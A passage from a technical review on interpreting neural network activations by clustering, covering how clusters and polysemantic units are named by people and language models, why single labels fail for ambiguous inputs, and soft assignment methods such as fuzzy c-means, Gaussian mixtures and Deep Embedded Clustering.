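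Annotators found no meaning in 13% of the last layer's clusters, while half of that layer's clusters didn't match even a broad part of speech, so many of the unmatched clusters must have been meaningful to people. *ConceptX* (2022), a platform for this kind of analysis, combines the two methods. It labels clusters automatically where a known category fits, so annotators don't have to name those by hand.

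Dalvi and colleagues later applied the names to new text, first by assigning each new word to the nearest centroid. This was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. A classifier trained on the cluster members worked better, with a precision of 75% on held-out examples. Naming an irregular cluster from its central members can also be misleading, since the members near the centroid may not be typical of the whole.

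### Names written by language models

Sharma and colleagues first had computer science students name 500 clusters of code tokens by hand. This was slow, so they gave the task to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Their early prompts contained only the tokens, and GPT-4o labelled a cluster of "<" symbols as opening brackets, although the code used them to mark constraints on types. They later added the surrounding code, worked examples and instructions for common confusions to the prompts.

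With the improved prompts, 95.8% of the names were acceptable. GPT-4o's labels were better than the students' for 83.2% of the clusters on meaning and 38.4% on syntax. "Same" was also a possible answer, so the students' labels were not necessarily better on syntax for the other clusters.

These figures come from a single expert, who could see which label was GPT-4o's. They measure which label the expert preferred, not how often GPT-4o and a person would independently choose the same name. The study suggests that a language model can replace hurried student annotators for this task, but it doesn't establish that the model's names are correct.

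The choice of evidence also affects the name. In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), the language model Mistral names each cluster in two to six words, based on up to 20 of the cluster's most frequent tokens, four passages in which they occur, and the ten words that the network most often predicts next. The predictions can help distinguish clusters that contain similar words but lead to different outputs. The paper describes the names as "hypotheses for inspection" and doesn't use them to form the clusters or measure their quality, so a bad name can't distort those results.

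Some image networks make it possible to name a concept without a labeller. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, use this to name the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in CLIP's image network. For a direction p, they choose the word w that maximises

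cos(p, T(w)),

where T(w) is the text network's vector for the word. Their vocabulary consists of the 20,000 most frequent English words. The same calculation could name a cluster by using its centroid as p.

This method always picks the closest word, even if none fits. Rao and colleagues therefore asked people whether the images for each concept had something in common. The answers were less positive for concepts whose closest word had a low similarity. A low similarity can thus serve as a warning, although it may only mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word.

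### When one unit needs several names

Researchers also use clustering to interpret single units. Without clustering, they usually collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and describe what those inputs share. This fails for polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, because a single name either covers only one of the meanings or is so vague that it covers almost anything.

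A polysemantic unit, which has several meanings, is a different problem from an ambiguous input. A unit may respond to both apples and sports fields even though each photograph that activates it shows only one of them. A photograph of a dog beside a bicycle needs two labels even if the network has a separate, single-meaning unit for each. The several labels on a BERT cluster are a third case, because every member of the cluster has all of the properties, whereas each input to a polysemantic unit typically fits just one of the unit's descriptions.

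O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, separate a unit's meanings by clustering the whole layer's activations. For each of the 2,048 units in a late layer of Inception-V3, they took the 100 images that activated it most and grouped them by the distance between their activations. Agglomerative clustering with a distance limit determined the number of groups, and k-means then assigned the images. After removing outliers and groups of fewer than five images, they averaged the activations in each remaining group to get a vector for its concept.

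Unit 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and a few net-like patterns. The method found separate vectors for apples and sports and dropped the three images of nets. Only 52 of the 100 images that most activated the unit remained at the end, so the two names describe about half of them. Unit 1 responded to underwater scenes, which the method divided into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral. The two groups merged when the distance limit was raised. The number of meanings found in a unit therefore depends on the settings, as does the number of clusters in a layer.

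Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do something similar for language models, but use a separate language model to help cluster the texts. For each unit, they select 1,000 passages from the top 1% of its activations. The separate model turns each passage into a vector, and k-means divides the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, then describes each cluster from the 20 passages in it that activate the unit most. Because the vectors come from a separate model, the clusters reflect what the passages are about but don't show that the network under study handles them differently.

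One unit in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, had appeared on a list of neurons that might have a single meaning. PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before certain nouns. These look like several meanings, though quantities and indefinite articles are arguably related, since *a* and *two* both indicate how many.

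Kopf and colleagues test a description by having Gemini write ten new texts that fit it, then comparing how strongly these and 1,000 random texts activate the unit. They score the comparison as in Rumbelow's benchmark, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect description scores 1. The next table gives the average scores for 60 units in GPT-2 XL. GPT-Explain is an earlier method that produces one description per unit.

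| Descriptions | Best one per unit | Average |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 5 clusters | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM, 1 cluster | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PRISM, 10 clusters | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 5 descriptions taken from other units | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-Explain | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's main result, PRISM scores 0.85 and GPT-Explain scores 0.64, but PRISM's score is the best of five descriptions and GPT-Explain's comes from only one. Picking the best of five helps a lot even when the descriptions are wrong, since five descriptions of other units reach 0.65, about the same as GPT-Explain. PRISM still does better in fairer comparisons. It scores 0.75 with one cluster, and with five it scores well above the descriptions of other units. But its average score falls as the number of clusters grows, so many of the additional descriptions are poor.

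The score also depends on which language model writes the test texts. When three other models replaced Gemini, PRISM still came first, but its lead over GPT-Explain shrank from 0.21 to between 0.04 and 0.11. On sparse autoencoder features, PRISM's best descriptions tied with a competing method's in GPT-2 Small (0.57 each) and scored lower in Gemma (0.54 against 0.58).

PRISM always produces five descriptions, even for a unit with only one meaning. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar the five descriptions are and treat low similarity as a sign of several meanings. Seven people wrote their own descriptions for eight units and rated how similar the descriptions of each unit were. For one polysemantic unit, their similarity rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. The ratings followed PRISM's scores closely overall, but eight units are too few to say how often the two would disagree.

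### Splitting a unit into parts

These methods describe a unit's meanings but don't change the unit. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) replaces the unit with several subunits that add up to it exactly. The method relies on the idea that different concepts reach a unit through different units in the previous layer.

Before the nonlinear function, a unit's value is W·q + b, where q is the previous layer's activation, W holds the unit's weights and b is a constant. Each earlier unit's contribution is its entry in q times the matching weight. Bağcı and colleagues take the inputs that activate the unit most, collect the contributions for each input into a vector, scale each vector to length one and cluster the vectors with HDBSCAN. Each cluster becomes a subunit. If an earlier unit contributes much more to some clusters than to the others, its weight goes to those clusters' subunits.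 Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally.

For example, suppose a unit has the weights (2, 3, 1) and responds to dogs and oceans. The first earlier unit matters mainly for dogs, the second mainly for oceans, and the third for both. The dog subunit gets the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the ocean subunit gets (0, 3, 0.5). For an input with q = (1, 0, 2), the original unit gives 4, ignoring the constant. The dog subunit gives 3 and the ocean subunit gives 1, which also add up to 4.

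Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on DINOv2, an image network, against sparse autoencoders and other methods:

- **Coherence of the top images.** A score based on how similar a unit's most activating images are to each other rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits. The best sparse autoencoder reached 56.9.
- **Predictability from a name.** When a single concept had to predict a unit's activations on all images, the subunits scored 34.1, the original units 10.5 and the best sparse autoencoder 33.0. The lead over the autoencoder is small, given a standard deviation of 0.85 between DUNE's runs.
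- **Ranking by language models.** Judges that could see images ranked DUNE second, after a matrix factorisation method that reduced the network's accuracy from 84.3% to 78.3%.

DUNE left the accuracy unchanged. The subunits' weights always add up to the original ones, so even a random division would have preserved the accuracy, and this result gives no evidence that the subunits correspond to real concepts. That evidence has to come from the coherence scores and from interventions. In one intervention, Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits linked to an object, such as a cake, in a captioning model. At several rates of removing the object, the captions still mentioned more of the other objects than with the competing methods.

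DUNE treats each unit separately, so subunits of different units can encode the same concept. It also applies only to layers that compute simple weighted sums, which excludes the attention heads of language models.

### Can people find a name for any group?

People and language models can both find patterns in random collections. A person given twenty unrelated words may well come up with "things in a house" or "slightly old-fashioned". Kopf and colleagues tested this in a language model by assigning sentences to clusters at random, so that the members had nothing in common. Gemini's descriptions of these clusters still scored 0.54 on average, and 0.68 when they counted only the best of five. A plausible name, or a respectable score for the best of several names, is therefore weak evidence that a cluster is real.

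Researchers have often responded by measuring whether people agree. Dalvi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.61 for the question whether a cluster is meaningful. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E),

where P is the observed share of agreement and E the share expected by chance. The correction matters here. The raw agreement was 92%, but two people who each say yes 87% of the time would agree on about 77% of clusters without looking at them. The figure also compares each annotator with the final answer, which the annotators had helped to settle, so agreement between two independent people may be lower. And since the question was only whether a cluster is meaningful, it doesn't tell us whether they would have chosen the same name.

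The odd-one-out test is stricter because it has a right answer. O'Mahony and colleagues showed eight people images for one concept with an intruder from another, often from the same unit. Everyone found the intruder every time, much like the participants in the test of ACE. The researchers also showed people four groups of images, each with a proposed label, and people agreed with the label in 31 of 32 answers (97%). The intruder test is good evidence that the groups are coherent. Agreeing with a suggested label is much easier, and is weak evidence that no other label would have been just as acceptable. Both tests used only the images that matched each concept best.

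A name should also help people predict something they haven't seen. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), annotators saw only a cluster's word cloud and guessed whether the network had classified a film review as positive or negative. With ordinary clustering, their guesses matched the network's answer 54% of the time, which is close to chance if the two answers are about equally common. The annotators still agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.59), so agreement between people can't replace a test against the network itself. With the paper's own method, which learns a codebook, the guesses matched 78% of the time and kappa was 0.86.

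Kopf and colleagues' test with newly written texts also checks predictions, and its advantage is that a name can fail. The test works best with a control, such as names borrowed from other units or decoys mixed in with the real clusters, as in a test described later on clusters from a Qwen model. Passing the test shows only which inputs belong together. To find out whether the network uses the named property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

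## Why does one label per input fail when the input is ambiguous?

Hard clustering replaces each activation with a code of K digits, one for each cluster, and exactly one of the digits is 1:

c ∈ {0, 1}ᴷ, with c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K = 1.

Such a code has only K possible values, so it carries at most log₂ K bits. In Rumbelow's example from the language model Gemma-2-2B, her method turns an activation of 2,304 numbers into one of 203 region numbers, which carries at most 7.7 bits. Much of the lost detail is unnecessary, but the code also drops the distances to the other centroids, so an activation halfway between dogs and bicycles can get the same code as a typical dog. Two nearly identical activations on opposite sides of a border get codes as different as those of a dog and a truck.

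### Counting coloured shapes

Suppose an activation depends on two properties of the input, colour (red or blue) and shape (circle or square). Colour moves the activation a distance a to the right or left, and shape moves it a distance b up or down. The four kinds of input then lie at the corners of a rectangle, (±a, ±b). Four clusters describe them perfectly, but the red inputs are split between two clusters, red circles and red squares, and someone has to notice what the two have in common.

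With only two clusters, k-means can separate the activations by colour or by shape, but not both. If it splits them by colour, the centroids are at (a, 0) and (−a, 0), and each activation has a squared distance of b² from its centroid. Splitting by shape gives a² instead. With a = 3 and b = 1, the squared distances are 1 for colour and 9 for shape, so k-means, which minimises squared distance, splits by colour. Each cluster then contains as many circles as squares, so neither reflects shape, even though shape affects every activation. K-means splits by colour because colour moves the activations further than shape does, and it would do so even if the network's output depended mostly on shape.

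Each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of combinations, so m independent properties need 2ᵐ clusters. That is 1,024 clusters for ten properties and about a million for twenty. If several labels can apply at once, m labels are enough, one for each property, such as "red", "circle" or "striped". For properties with more than two values, hard clustering needs as many clusters as the product of the numbers of values, while multi-label assignment needs only as many labels as their sum. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures need 1,000 clusters or 30 labels.

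If every combination of properties needed its own cluster, there would soon be more clusters than data points. Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's activations for about 210,000 word occurrences. Twenty yes-or-no properties that combine freely would require about a million clusters, or roughly five for every word occurrence.

This is the worst case, because real properties don't combine freely. Few bananas are blue, for example. No digit is both a 3 and a 7, so ten clusters are enough for ten digits.

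### Colour words in a language model

Rumbelow tested this on real activations with 300 short prompts such as "40 (blue) red". Each had a number, a colour in brackets and a different colour at the end, both chosen from red, blue and yellow. She clustered the activations of the final word in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Her method starts a new region whenever an activation is farther than a set threshold from all existing regions, so the number of regions isn't fixed in advance, and a smaller threshold gives more of them.

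The table shows how well the regions matched two ways of sorting the prompts. The score is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

| Regions | Match with the ordered colour pair | Match with the final colour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With three regions, the method sorted the prompts perfectly by final colour and ignored the colour in brackets. With seven, it separated the six colour pairs almost perfectly. Smaller thresholds only split the pairs further and never produced a region for a bracketed colour alone. In another version, where yellow appeared only in brackets, the finer setting gave four regions, "(blue) red", "(yellow) red", "(red) blue" and "(yellow) blue", but none for yellow alone.

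The activations did contain the bracketed colour, but hard assignment loses it by keeping only the nearest region. With three regions, the nearest always corresponded to the final colour, the second-nearest to the bracketed colour and the third to the colour that was absent.

The experiment is small and artificial, and Rumbelow set the thresholds using the same prompts, but the results match what we would expect from the rectangle. She expects the same with ordinary text, where coarse regions might group colour words by colour, finer ones by colour and language, and still finer ones by colour, language and grammatical role. Each added property multiplies the number of regions, and none of them represents language alone.

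### Either, both or in between

An input can be ambiguous in three ways, and a forced single label causes a different problem in each.

**The input could be either of two things.** Hard assignment gives the blurred digit the label of the nearer centroid, even if the two distances are almost equal, so a trivial change such as a new random starting point can reverse the choice. If both readings are equally likely, about half of these labels will be wrong, and you can't tell which ones from the labels alone.

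Words can be ambiguous in this way too. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for sparse autoencoder features that are active on the same words in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. For each pair of features, they divided the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They then kept only the strongest links, which left small groups of features. (These are groups of features, whereas the clusters discussed so far are groups of activations.)

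In GPT-2 Small, one group of five features responded mainly to the word "how". Different features were active for questions ("How did you guys meet?"), for degree ("how difficult this issue is") and for manner ("how doctors can ethically use…"). On phrases that were harder to classify, such as "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement, activity was split between features for different readings. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this split may represent the model's uncertainty. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't test it, since it shows only which features are active together.

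When an input shows two things at once, such as a dog beside a bicycle, a single label leaves one of them out. Dividing the image into segments, as ACE does, can give each its own label. Segmenting doesn't help with a red circle, because the colour and the shape occupy the same part of the image.

**The concept is a matter of degree.** A hard border splits a gradual change into two categories, as when k-means cuts the radio receiver's band of noise levels into pieces. Clarke and colleagues found a similar gradation in a group of Gemma-2-2B features that are active on the word "of" in phrases about quantities. One feature was active throughout, another responded mainly to "some of", and another mainly to "all of". The "some of" feature was the stronger of the last two for "many of", and the "all of" feature was stronger for "almost all of", so their relative strength followed the quantity.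 A hard border would have to fall between "many of" and "almost all of", and any position would be arbitrary.

These examples come from a search for groups that made sense, so they don't show how common such groups are. Features were active together less often in larger autoencoders, and a sparser autoencoder separated the quantities into more distinct categories. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small autoencoder may have separate features for "red" and "circle" where a larger one has room for a single "red circle" feature. If so, sparse autoencoders can also move towards giving each combination its own label.

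An activation's position doesn't reveal which kind of ambiguity is present, since all three can put it midway between two centroids.

### What happens to the centroids and the names

Ambiguous inputs also shift the centroids of the clusters they join. For example, activations might lie on a line, with 80 photographs of dogs at 0, 80 of bicycles at 10, and 20 that show both at 5. If k-means puts the mixed photographs with the dogs, the centroid of the dog cluster moves from 0 to 1. In general, if a share s of a cluster's members lies halfway to another group, the centroid moves s/2 of the way to that group. If this centroid is used as the vector for "dog", the vector will also partly represent bicycles.

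The move also makes the choice look more certain than it was. The border between the clusters is now at 5.5, so all the mixed photographs are clearly on the dog side. If k-means had first put them with the bicycles, the border would be at 4.5 and they would stay with the bicycles. Both results have the same total squared distance, so neither is better by the measure k-means minimizes.

The cluster's name depends on which members the annotator sees. The photographs nearest the centroid all show dogs, so an annotator who sees only those will name the cluster "dogs" and miss the bicycles. An annotator who sees a random sample might choose a vaguer name, such as "pets outdoors". If K is larger and there are enough mixed photographs, they may form their own cluster, "dogs with bicycles", which is accurate but adds another combination to the list.

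### How common are ambiguous inputs?

The best evidence comes from people who label images. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had about 51 people classify each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each person chose one of the ten labels per image, and the resulting 511,400 judgments make up a dataset called CIFAR-10H.

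Unanimous agreement is a poor measure of ambiguity, because one careless click among 51 annotators is enough to break it. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that the annotators agreed unanimously on only 35.7% of the images, while eight image networks all agreed on 83.5%. If every voter, human or network, independently chose a wrong label 2% of the time, 51 voters would agree on 36% of the images and eight voters on 85%. Careless errors and the number of voters could therefore produce both figures without any real ambiguity, so the figures don't establish that most of the images are ambiguous or that the networks fail to detect ambiguity.

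The pattern of disagreement is better evidence of ambiguity. The second most common label tended to be a related one, such as dog for cat or horse for deer, while random mistakes would be spread over all the classes. Some images were hard to recognise, and *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes a picture of a deer on which the annotators didn't agree at all.

Singh and Pakrashi also analysed 3,572 photographs of facial expressions, each rated by up to ten people. The raters were unanimous on 28.0% of them. If each rater made a mistake 2% of the time, ten raters would still all agree on 82% of the photographs, so occasional mistakes can't explain the disagreement. People often disagreed about whether a face was sad or neutral. We can't tell from the votes alone whether such a face is hard to read or only slightly sad.

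Discarding the minority votes loses useful information. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of image network, once with single labels and once with the full distribution of votes. Training on the full distribution raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on images less like those used in training. The gains were small but appeared for every network and test set.

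Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree. In sharper photographs, the more common problem is that several things are visible. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Of these images, 33.3% needed more than one label and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also showed a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone, a hooded sweatshirt and several other things that have their own classes.

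ImageNet's original labels show how arbitrary a single label can be. Volkov and colleagues note that the label typically came from the search query that had retrieved the image, and often didn't name the most prominent object. Labeling the most prominent object wouldn't solve the problem, because people disagree about which object that is, and many images contain several equally prominent ones.

Figures like this 33.3% depend on which images the annotators check and how hard they look. Four earlier audits found between 11.0% and 21.6%. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) cites another, based on 1,000 random images, that found 30.0%. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports roughly 40% for a selection of 625 classes. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators for every visible object, then dropped this rule because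 some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from context. They think the initial rule explains why their figure is higher than those of the four earlier audits.

The choice of categories also matters. In *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025), annotators labelled 25,200 images by the action shown, and the images had an average of 4.74 valid verbs each.

All these figures describe what people see in the images. A network's activations may not represent the bicycle at all, in which case clustering them can't discard it. The audits show that a single label often leaves out something true about the image, but they don't measure how often it leaves out something the network represents.

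### Does hard clustering find worse concepts in practice?

In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) compared hard clustering with sparse autoencoders. They started with networks trained to recognise broad concepts, such as "contains vegetables", and to produce a vector for each one. They searched these vectors for narrower concepts that nobody had labelled during training, such as onions and carrots. A sparse autoencoder can mark a picture as containing both, whereas their clustering method, which uses the silhouette score to set the number of groups, puts each picture in exactly one group.

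Hill and colleagues trained a new network on the labels each method produced, then tested it against held-out labels for the narrower concepts. They used the same kind of score as Rumbelow's benchmark, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Hard clustering | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Artificial shapes | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Birds | 0.90 | 0.85 |
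| Computer-generated kitchens | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Hard clustering did at least as well on three of these datasets. As one would expect, it did well on digits, since the top digit can't be both a 6 and a 7. It came second only on the kitchens, where several fruits or vegetables can appear together. That fits the argument against single labels, but the gap of 0.02 is smaller than the standard deviation of hard clustering's score between runs (0.03).

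The two methods' scores are also hard to compare directly, because Hill and colleagues matched the discovered concepts to the known ones differently for each method. For the autoencoder, they paired each known concept with the feature that fitted it best, provided the match was good enough. For clustering, they paired each cluster with the known concept it fitted best and merged duplicates. The averages may therefore cover different concepts. More importantly, a known concept that no cluster matched didn't count against clustering. If onions were grouped into a cluster of carrots, the score would only show how well the network recognised carrots. The results show that hard clusters can be good concepts, but they don't measure how many concepts the clusters miss.

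### When one label is enough

Researchers often need only one label per input. In Rumbelow's experiment, three regions identified the final colour without error. Even by Volkov and colleagues' strict count, 63% of the ImageNet images had exactly one valid label.

Single labels are also easier to read, because hard clustering gives each token one cluster with one name. Clarke and colleagues found that about 30 features were active on each token in the larger sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. Someone who wants to know how the model treats a token has to interpret all 30 or decide which to ignore.

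Hard clustering usually takes little compute too, as the k-means timings on 500,000 tokens showed. Hill and colleagues found that it took a lot, but only because they repeated the clustering for every possible number of groups.

Even if each small piece of an input gets only one label, the whole input can have several. Rumbelow assigned each token to a single region and described a text by the share of its tokens in each region. A text about a dog and a bicycle can then have both concepts, as long as they appear in different words. A simple classifier using these shares reached 90.5% of the accuracy it had with the full activations when there were 20,295 regions, and 82% when there were 203.

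Where one label isn't enough, keeping the missing information may take little extra work. Standard k-means already computes the distance to every centroid to find the nearest one, but hard assignment then discards those distances.

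## How do soft and multi-label assignment work?

Soft assignment turns the distances that k-means discards into shares that sum to one. Multi-label assignment scores each cluster separately.

One small example illustrates most of the formulas. Five activations lie on a line at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10. The ones at 0 and 1 come from photographs of dogs, the ones at 9 and 10 come from photographs of bicycles, and the one at 5 comes from a photograph whose subject we don't know. The centroids are at 0.5 and 9.5.

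### Fuzzy c-means

Fuzzy c-means is the soft version of k-means. It minimises

Σᵢ Σₖ uᵢₖᵐ ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²,

where uᵢₖ is the membership of activation i in cluster k. Each activation's memberships must sum to one. The exponent m is greater than one and controls how soft the result is. For given centroids, the best memberships for an activation are

uₖ = dₖ^(−2/(m−1)) / Σⱼ dⱼ^(−2/(m−1)),

where dₖ is its distance to centroid k. With m = 2, a common choice, membership is proportional to one divided by the squared distance. The activation at 0 has squared distances of 0.25 and 90.25, which gives weights of 4 and 0.011 and memberships of 0.997 and 0.003. The activation at 5 gets 0.5 and 0.5. With m = 3, the activation at 0 would get 0.95 and 0.05. As m approaches 1, the memberships approach hard assignment.

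In a full run, the algorithm alternates between updating the memberships and moving each centroid to the mean of all activations, weighted by uᵐ. The activation at 5 has a weight of 0.25 in both clusters, so it pulls both centroids inwards, to about 1 and 9. K-means would put it in only one cluster. If that were the dog cluster, its centroid would move to 2 and the other would stay at 9.5. Soft assignment therefore makes the distortion smaller and spreads it evenly between the two centroids.

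*NeurCAM* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2024) applies the same loss to deep representations of text. It measures distances in the deep representation, but computes memberships by adding up contributions from single words and pairs of words. A reader can then see which words increased a text's membership in a cluster.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture treats the activations as random draws from several bell-shaped clouds. The membership of an activation x in cloud k is the probability that this cloud produced it,

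rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ),

where πₖ is the cloud's share of the data, μₖ its centre and Σₖ its width and shape, and N is the height of the bell curve at x. These are the responsibilities that Shafran and colleagues use. If all clouds are round and have equal shares and the same width σ, rₖ is proportional to exp(−dₖ²/2σ²).

This function falls much faster with distance than the one in fuzzy c-means. An activation at 4 would get a dog membership of 0.71 from fuzzy c-means, 0.9999 from a mixture with σ = 1, and 0.73 from a mixture with σ = 3. The estimated width therefore largely determines how certain the memberships look.

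The usual way to fit a mixture is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between computing memberships and re-estimating the clouds. Soft assignment affects which clusters the algorithm finds, as well as how it describes them. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1997), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering*, argue that k-means consistently finds clusters that overlap less than EM's. So well-separated clusters from k-means are weak evidence that the activations themselves are well separated.

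### Deep Embedded Clustering

Xie, Girshick and Farhadi introduced Deep Embedded Clustering (DEC) in *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis* (2015). DEC learns a compressed representation and the clusters together. An autoencoder first learns to compress each input x to a short vector z and rebuild x from z. DEC then discards the decoder and keeps training the encoder, now together with the cluster centres.

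*Adversarial Deep Embedded Clustering* (2019) gives the memberships as

qₖ = (1 + dₖ²/α)^(−(α+1)/2) / Σⱼ (1 + dⱼ²/α)^(−(α+1)/2),

where dₖ is the distance from z to centre k. The curve comes from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve. With the default α = 1, the weight of a cluster is simply 1/(1 + d²). In the example, the activation at 0 has weights of 0.8 and 0.011, so its memberships are 0.986 and 0.014. As α grows, the curve approaches the Gaussian one.

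DEC has no labels to train on, so it makes its own targets by sharpening the memberships:

pᵢₖ = (qᵢₖ²/fₖ) / Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ²/fⱼ), where fₖ = Σᵢ qᵢₖ.

Squaring the memberships favours the larger ones, and dividing by fₖ, the total membership of cluster k, keeps large clusters from dominating. Training then reduces the gap between the targets pᵢₖ and the memberships qᵢₖ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ log(pᵢₖ/qᵢₖ). This is meant to use the confident assignments to improve the uncertain ones.

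If we add a sixth activation at 4, its membership in the dog cluster is 0.70 and its target is 0.83, so training pulls it towards that cluster. This helps if the photograph shows a dog from an unusual angle, but not if it shows a dog and a bicycle, because the bicycle's share of the membership shrinks. DEC starts with soft memberships and trains them to become harder. Later variants often end with hard assignments. *SDEC* (2025), for example, assigns each input only to the cluster with its highest membership.

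The encoder also moves the points while it learns, so tight clusters at the end may partly result from the training. DEC is still used outside interpretability. *Unsupervised Deep Learning Method for Clustering KAGRA O3GK Transient Noise Data* (2026) applies it to short bursts of noise in a gravitational-wave detector.

### An image classifier rebuilt from soft clusters

Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, used DEC to explain a trained network. They saved the activations of a ResNet-56, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, at four layers spread from the first to the last. Without changing the ResNet, they trained a separate DEC model for each layer to compress the activations from between 4,096 and 16,384 numbers to 20 and sort them into 15 soft clusters.

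They then built a simple classifier, called a surrogate, from the clusters. For each cluster z, they counted how often each class y occurred among the training images. The surrogate's prediction for a new image is the average of these class shares, weighted by the image's memberships:

p(y|x) = Σₖ p(y|zₖ) p(zₖ|x).

Suppose an image has a membership of 0.7 in a cluster that is 90% horses and 0.3 in one that is 50% horses. Its probability of being a horse is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Liu and Arık averaged the predictions from the four layers with equal weights.

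| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.869 | 0.845 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Fidelity is the share of test images for which the surrogate gives the same answer as the network. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate agrees with the network on most images, so the clusters retain most of the information the network uses for its decision. But images of the same class already lie close together in the last layer, where 15 clusters are enough to separate ten classes. The average over layers doesn't show how much the clusters in earlier layers contribute. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate disagrees with the network on 39% of the images, and its clusters can't explain those decisions well.

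The clusters from the first layer mostly reflected colour and simple shapes. One contained a cat and a frog with similar outlines in greyish green. In the last layer, some clusters were narrower than the classes, such as one of horses whose bodies faced in the same direction.

Liu and Arık also ran two user studies. In the first, 18 people saw a CIFAR-100 test image and 12 training images, three from each of four sources, and picked the training image most similar to the test image. They made 316 choices:

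| Source of the training images | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| The ten nearest images by Liu and Arık's method | 130 |
| Random images with the test image's true narrow label | 117 |
| The ten nearest images by the network's last hidden activation | 56 |
| Random images from the predicted broad class | 13 |

The method clearly beat the last hidden activation, which fits the idea that earlier layers hold visual details that later layers lose. Its lead over images with the same narrow label is small enough to be due to chance.

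The second study used photographs of magnetic tiles and a network that classified them as defective or not with an accuracy of 0.94. In 419 trials, 16 people saw a tile, the network's prediction and three training images as evidence, and rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 5. Average trust was 3.67 with images chosen by the method and 3.91 when these also had to share the predicted label. It was 2.59 with random images, 3.01 when these shared the predicted label, and 2.95 when they matched the tile's specific defect type, or its lack of defects.

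Higher trust is good only when the prediction is correct. Liu and Arık measured how persuasive the evidence was and stated that the prediction need not be correct, so an explanation that makes people trust wrong predictions would also have scored well.

Neither study tests soft assignment. The method chose similar images by their distances in the compressed spaces, without using the cluster memberships. The memberships were probably also nearly hard, because Liu and Arık set α to 100. In the five-point example, this would raise the dog membership of an activation at 4 from 0.70 to more than 0.999.

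### Both, either or neither

Suppose another activation lies 100 units from the line, directly above 5. It resembles neither dogs nor bicycles. It is equally far from both centroids, so fuzzy c-means, the equal-width mixture and DEC all give it memberships of 0.5 and 0.5, the same as the activation at 5. Memberships that sum to one only compare the clusters with each other, so they can't show that an activation is far from all of them.

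They also can't show that an input fully belongs to two clusters, so a photograph that fully shows a dog and a bicycle can't get 1 for each. *Bounded Fuzzy Possibilistic Method* (2019) points out that the memberships shrink further as more clusters apply. If a photograph shows ten things equally well, each gets 0.1, but in a photograph of one thing, a score of 0.1 would suggest that the thing being scored is absent.

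A Gaussian mixture at least has a clear interpretation, because it assumes that exactly one cloud produced each activation. Memberships of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore mean that either cloud could have produced it, with equal probability. A researcher can also detect an input that fits neither cloud by keeping the total height of the bell curves at x, which is minute for the outlier. The memberships don't show this, because their formula divides by that total. They are even more misleading when the clouds have different widths. If the bicycle cloud were twice as wide as the dog cloud, the mixture would assign the outlier to bicycles with near certainty, because the wider curve falls more slowly.

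### Scoring each cluster by itself

Krishnapuram and Keller's possibilistic c-means drops the requirement that memberships sum to one. The score for a cluster, often called typicality, then depends only on the distance to that cluster's centroid. With the exponent set to 2, it is

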